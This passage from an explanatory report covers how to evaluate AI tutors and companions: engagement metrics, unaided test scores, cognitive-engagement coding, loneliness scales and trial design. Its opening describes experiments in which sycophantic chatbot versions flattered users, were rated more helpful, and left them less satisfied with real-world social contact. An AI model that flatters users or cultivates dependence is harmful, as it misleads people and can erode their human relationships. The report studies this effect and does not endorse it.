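In another of their experiments, 592 people discussed a problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral version, then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who used the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD).

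Ibrahim and colleagues then followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants with an AI had 12 conversations with it. Those with the sycophantic version found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than those with the neutral one, but they were less satisfied with their real-world social contact (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). They spent no less time with other people. Their emotional wellbeing did not differ, and the warmer AI in the trial by Kirk and colleagues also produced no lasting gain in wellbeing.

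The drop in social satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered that measure as exploratory. They also chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so the difference may be smaller in everyday chats. Even so, ratings after each conversation would have favoured the sycophantic version throughout the three weeks.

### What companies say they aim for

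OpenAI now says that it does not aim to maximize the time people spend in ChatGPT. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that spending less time is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. It also says that the company has changed how it uses feedback and is trying to measure long-term usefulness. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) states, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

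These statements don't rule out other kinds of engagement. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats returning as a sign that the product is useful. That inference is weaker for people who use ChatGPT as a companion, because they may return for relief that doesn't last.

The January statement also announced advertising, which usually earns more when people use a product more. By May 2026, OpenAI planned to extend its advertising trial to five more countries, including Britain and Japan (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). Communicate reports that Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, has warned about the commercial incentives. Outsiders can't check which reward signals OpenAI uses, so they have to take its word or test how the chatbot behaves.

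*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a different approach, in which a wellbeing chatbot is trained on a mixture of signals, including signs of therapeutic progress, so that training does not reward retention alone. The researchers also checked for signs of distress and would have stopped the experiment if these had risen. But the signals are still behaviour in the chat, and training could raise them without helping anyone.

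### When people practise too little

Raising use can be the right goal when a tool works but people rarely use it, as with Khan Academy in Uttar Pradesh. It is harder to tell whether an AI tutor can raise both practice and test scores by changing what it offers. The best evidence on this comes from Taiwan.

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. All students had the same lessons and the same AI tutor, which avoided giving answers until they had made an effort. Half of the students, chosen at random, worked through a fixed series of problems from easy to hard. For the others, an algorithm estimated each student's skill and learning speed, partly from their attempts and their chats with the tutor. It then simulated sequences of problems and picked the student's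 next problem from the sequence with the best expected performance.

On a written exam without devices, students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 SD higher. Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The adaptive and comparison groups completed about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent more time and made more attempts, which statistically accounted for its whole gain.

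That link is less certain than the gain itself, because nobody randomised how long students worked. The adaptive group also got harder problems on average, which may have taken longer and taught more. Chung and colleagues argue that difficulty alone can't explain the result, but their evidence comes from a pilot with 28 students. The main analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 participants and excludes dropouts, although dropout did not differ significantly between the groups.

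The algorithm selected problems to raise students' estimated skill, and the extra time was a by-product. The trial therefore shows that a better tutor can hold students' attention for longer, but it did not test whether a tutor improves when it is trained to hold attention. Trials that add only a streak counter or a reminder to an AI tutor, and then test students without the tutor, are hard to find. Tuning these features to raise use should be safer than tuning the tutor's replies because it leaves the explanations unchanged, although some students may open the tutor only to keep a streak going.

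## Which measures could replace time and satisfaction?

Developers who stop optimizing an AI tutor for time on task or satisfaction ratings still need measures they can collect within days, because they can't wait a school term to judge every change to the software. Some quick measures reflect learning much better than time on task does, but developers still have to confirm them with a slower test. The same is true of companions, although their outcomes are harder to measure.

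### Answers without help

Tutoring software already records whether students get the next question right on the first attempt without help, which makes this a quick and inexpensive measure for a tutor. In *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*, Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026) use a version of it for Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo. They record whether a student who has talked to Khanmigo about one question then gets another question in the same exercise right without it.

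This measure leaves out students who give up and those who ask Khanmigo for help again. If a new version confused weaker students so much that they asked for help every time, only the stronger students would count, and the score could rise.

Recovery after a mistake has the same weakness. In *From Dialogue to Task*, Zhuang, Bakharia and colleagues (2026) studied AI helpers on a learning platform used in 40 university courses. Students who chatted with the AI soon after a wrong answer were less likely than other students to try again, but more likely to be right if they did. When the researchers counted every mistake, including those of students who didn't try again, chatting no longer had a clear advantage.

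Suppose 100 students make a mistake with each of two tutors. With the first, 50 try again and 40 succeed. With the second, 80 try again and 48 succeed. The first tutor has the better success rate among those who try again (80% against 60%), but the second helps more students recover.

The measured benefit of tutoring also depends on which questions pupils are tested on. In the Eedi trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, human tutoring led written hints by 26 percentage points when pupils retried the question they had just discussed. The lead fell to 8 points when the researchers also counted success on a follow-up question, partly because extra attempts give everyone more chances to be right. On the next topic, the lead was also far smaller than on the retry.

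### Coding what students write

Researchers can also judge cognitive engagement from students' messages. Many use ICAP, a scheme that Chi and Wylie (2014) set out in *The ICAP Framework*. It sorts what learners visibly do into four levels, from highest to lowest (interactive, constructive, active and passive), and predicts that they learn more at each higher level. The table uses invented messages about a problem in which the student has to find the price of 5 pounds of bananas, given that 3 pounds cost $1.47.

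| Level | What the student does | Sample message |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Takes in information or asks for it, adding nothing | "idk, what's the answer?" |
| Active | Works with the material without adding an idea | "1.47 divided by 3 is 0.49" |
| Constructive | Produces an idea or explanation that the material didn't contain | "One pound is 0.49, so I can multiply that by any number of pounds" |
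| Interactive | Builds on the tutor's ideas over several turns, while the tutor builds on the student's | "You found the price of one pound first, but couldn't I multiply 1.47 by 5/3?" |

Chi and Wylie count a computer as a partner at the interactive level if it responds to what the learner says. Weatherholtz, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Engagement in GenAI Tutor Conversations*, reserve that level for learners talking to each other and rate Khanmigo conversations on only the lower three. They checked that a language model agreed with a human expert about as often as two experts agreed with each other, then had it label about 200,000 conversations. The model labeled about 72% of them passive, 22% active and less than 1% constructive.

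Weatherholtz and colleagues then compared conversations by the same student. Students were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to get the next question on the same skill right after an active conversation than after a passive one, and about 10 points more likely after a constructive one. Counting turns would not have shown these differences, because the median conversation in the analysis had five turns at every level.

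The labels may partly reflect what students already knew, since a student who half understands a skill has more to explain. Students also used Khanmigo again on most of the next questions, so they had help with many of their correct answers.

Zhuang and colleagues found a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions that students wrote with an AI helper. Classmates rated the questions 4.33 out of 5 when the chat had been constructive or interactive, and 4.08 when it had been passive or active. The ratings had no clear link with how often students went from the chat back to their work. But the students had the AI's help while writing, so the ratings don't show what they could have written alone.

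In *Questioning central assumptions of the ICAP framework*, Thurn, Edelsbrunner and colleagues (2023) object that visible behaviour is an unreliable sign of thinking. A student may think hard while listening in silence, or copy from the board without thinking at all. They also consider the evidence for the ranking weak. In one of the studies supporters cite most, 42 engineering students learned about as much from constructive activities as from interactive ones. In other research, sixth-graders learned more algebra from direct instruction than from materials that required more visible activity. Thurn and colleagues recommend regular short tests instead. ICAP labels can still help a developer find conversations worth reading, but they are a poor substitute for a test.

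### Khan Academy's order of priority

Khan Academy treats unaided success on the next question and cognitive engagement as primary metrics. Its secondary metrics include the number of turns, reply speed and maths errors. Udeshi and colleagues will accept fewer turns if a primary metric improves, but require a justification for accepting a decline in a primary metric in exchange for more turns.

Two of their experiments show why the order matters. Installing a newer model in the component that checks students' maths raised cognitive engagement by 19% and reduced turns by 3.5%. Cutting the guidance that this component passed to the tutor lowered cognitive engagement by 18% but raised turns by 8%, so a team that looked only at turns would have preferred the second change.

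But the second change also made Khanmigo give away final answers 85% less often. Udeshi and colleagues think cognitive engagement fell because students then asked for the answer more often. Cognitive engagement can therefore fall when a tutor gets better at withholding answers, so developers can't treat every drop as a failure.

Khan Academy has not reported whether changes that raise these metrics also raise later test scores, and Weatherholtz and colleagues left the study of later tests to future research. Checking would take a set of trials that measured both the metrics and later scores. Most of Khan Academy's quick experiments can't be used for this because they randomly assign conversations instead of students, so one student may use both versions in the same week.

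Trends over time are also hard to interpret. Udeshi and colleagues' primary metrics improved over Thanksgiving and Christmas, probably because students who practise during the holidays are more motivated.

### Later tests and new problems

An unaided test given a week or more after the last session is slower but measures the outcome much more directly. The delay matters particularly for AI tutors because Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review, describes studies in which overdependence on chatbots impaired memory formation. The test requires class time and tracking down absent students.

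The test should include transfer problems, which apply the same idea in a new form. For example, a student who has practised calculating banana prices might have to work out how many pages a printer produces in 5 minutes if it produces 12 pages in 3 minutes. Someone who hasn't seen the tutor's exercises should write these problems, so that they don't favour one group.

OpenAI is trying to connect quick measures, taken from students' chats, with slower ones such as exam results. *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a measurement suite that OpenAI developed with the University of Tartu and Stanford. Software labels moments of learning in the chats and tracks behaviour such as persistence and planning. The suite also includes standard tests of memory and critical thinking, and can add exam scores from schools. When OpenAI announced the suite in March 2026,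 a validation study with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 was still under way. If the study shows that changes to the AI that improve scores based on the chats also improve later exam results, developers will have a much better reason to rely on those scores.

### Loneliness, wellbeing and daily life

For companions, the quickest useful measure is daily sampling, in which people answer a few questions on their phones at random times or every evening. The timing must not depend on when they use the companion, because answers collected only after a conversation will capture the relief and miss the rest of the day. Researchers should also report how many prompts people skipped, because people may be least likely to answer when they feel worst.

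The UCLA Loneliness Scale has 20 questions, each answered from "never" to "often", and *How (Not) to Measure Loneliness* found it in 64% of the studies in its database. A short version, which asks how often people feel left out, isolated or without companionship, is quicker to answer but covers less. Loneliness is only part of wellbeing, so a trial also needs a broader measure such as the World Health Organization's WHO-5, which asks how often in the past two weeks a person felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life.

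A single question about loneliness and a loneliness scale can classify the same person differently, even when both are reasonable measures. Chamberlain, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *Single-item versus scale*, compared the two in 43,235 middle-aged and older Canadians. The single question classed 24% as lonely and the three-question scale classed 23%, but only about 14% were lonely on both. About 19% were lonely on just one measure, and 67% on neither.

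One reason is that people understand the word "lonely" differently and some, such as older men, may be reluctant to admit to it, as Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) notes. The single question and the scale also cover different things. A widow with a busy family may miss her husband badly without feeling left out. In the Canadian data, widowed people made up 20% of those who were lonely only on the single question but 11% of those lonely only on the scale. The single question also asked about the past week, while the scale set no period.

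A single question can also miss small changes. Someone who feels slightly less lonely may still tick "some of the time", but change a few of their answers on a 20-question scale. Alma Economics (2025), in *Research on the measurement of loneliness*, a report for the British government, found no studies showing which scale detects change best, but recommends longer ones where people can manage them. ONS advises using both the direct question and the short scale, but scoring them separately. A trial should also name its main measure in advance, so that nobody can choose the more flattering result afterwards.

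Contact with other people needs its own measure, such as a diary of whom people met and for how long. This measure can't replace a loneliness scale, because 41% of the Canadians who were lonely on both measures had recently seen people from at least four of the survey's five groups, which included children, close friends and neighbours.

Signs of dependence can take months to appear. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) measures the urge to use the companion more and more, and other questionnaires cover lost sleep or distress without access. Failed attempts to cut down are especially informative, because they show a conflict between what people do and what they want. Some questionnaires also include time, such as the item "I progressively spend more time with AI conversational agents" in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026). Scores that include this item will tend to rise with time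 spent, even if nobody is struggling to stop.

Finally, researchers should contact people again three months after they stop using the companion to check whether they are still less lonely, which would show a lasting benefit. People who feel worse without it may have become dependent.

### A fair test of each tool

The table shows a possible study design for each kind of tool. The study lengths are judgements, meant to allow time for the novelty of the tool and the relief after a single conversation to wear off.

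| | AI tutor | AI companion |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Ordinary classes | People who want a companion, including lonely people and heavy users |
| Main comparison | Tutor against the same exercises with an answer key | Companion against texting a peer or another daily pastime |
| Time in both groups | Two 40-minute sessions a week for a term | 20 minutes a day for three months |
| Second comparison | Free use of the tutor against usual study | Free use of the companion against life as usual |
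| Outcomes | Unaided test with familiar and new problems | Full loneliness scale, wellbeing, human contact and signs of dependence, with daily samples |
| Follow-up | One week and three months after the last session | At the end of use and three months later |

Keeping time equal prevents a tool from getting better results merely because its users studied or socialised for longer. But with a fixed schedule, researchers can't measure how many hours a good tutor could save or how many evenings a companion could take up, so each design has a second comparison. Heavy companion users may find a 20-minute limit hard, so researchers would need to offer them support and let them leave the study.

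All four comparisons should include everyone assigned to a group. Researchers should keep testing people who stop using the tool, and report how many dropped out of each group and how those people had scored at the start. Suppose a tutor teaches nothing, and the 200 students in each group would average 50 points. If the 40 weakest, who average 30, leave the tutor group in frustration, the remaining 160 average 55, and the tutor appears to add 5 points.

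Detecting small effects requires large trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD, researchers need about 3,100 people split between two groups. Giving participants a test or questionnaire at the start can reduce that number, while assigning whole classes rather than individuals to groups raises it.

### What time data are still good for

Time data can show whether students in a trial used the tutor as much as planned. If the tutor group was meant to practise for 80 minutes a week but averaged 12, the trial tested a much weaker treatment than intended. Usage counts can also expose faults in random assignment. Khan Academy counts conversations in each version for this reason. An even split that produces 10,000 conversations in one version and 8,000 in the other suggests that something has gone wrong.

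Schools also need to know how many hours a gain takes. Suppose Tutor A raises scores by 0.10 SD for 20 extra hours of work, and Tutor B raises them by 0.08 SD on the same test for 8 extra hours. B's gain per hour is twice as large (0.010 SD against 0.005), so a school with a full timetable may prefer it. The gains have to be measured in a randomised comparison.

For companions, a sudden rise in use or a run of conversations at four in the morning can be a reason to ask whether someone is all right, but it is a poor basis for a diagnosis. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that their reports of their own behaviour did not fit time-based ideas of AI dependence. Suppose 2,000 of an app's 100,000 users are in trouble, and an alert for long sessions flags half of them along with 5% of everyone else. About one in six of the 5,900 people flagged would be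 in trouble, and the alert would miss the other 1,000 users who need help. Sending a friendly message to everyone flagged would do little harm, but locking them out of the app could be harmful.

Time on task can also help explain why a trial found no benefit. In a trial with more than 300 college students, OpenAI offered some of them ChatGPT's study mode for sessions of about 40 minutes, while the rest used ordinary online resources without AI. Among all students assigned, those offered study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, but OpenAI found no clear difference in neuroscience. Technical and onboarding problems affected how long some study-mode students studied for neuroscience, so the neuroscience result is weak evidence that study mode doesn't help. Researchers should decide before a trial how little use would count as a failure to deliver the intervention. Otherwise, they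 could blame low use for any disappointing result.
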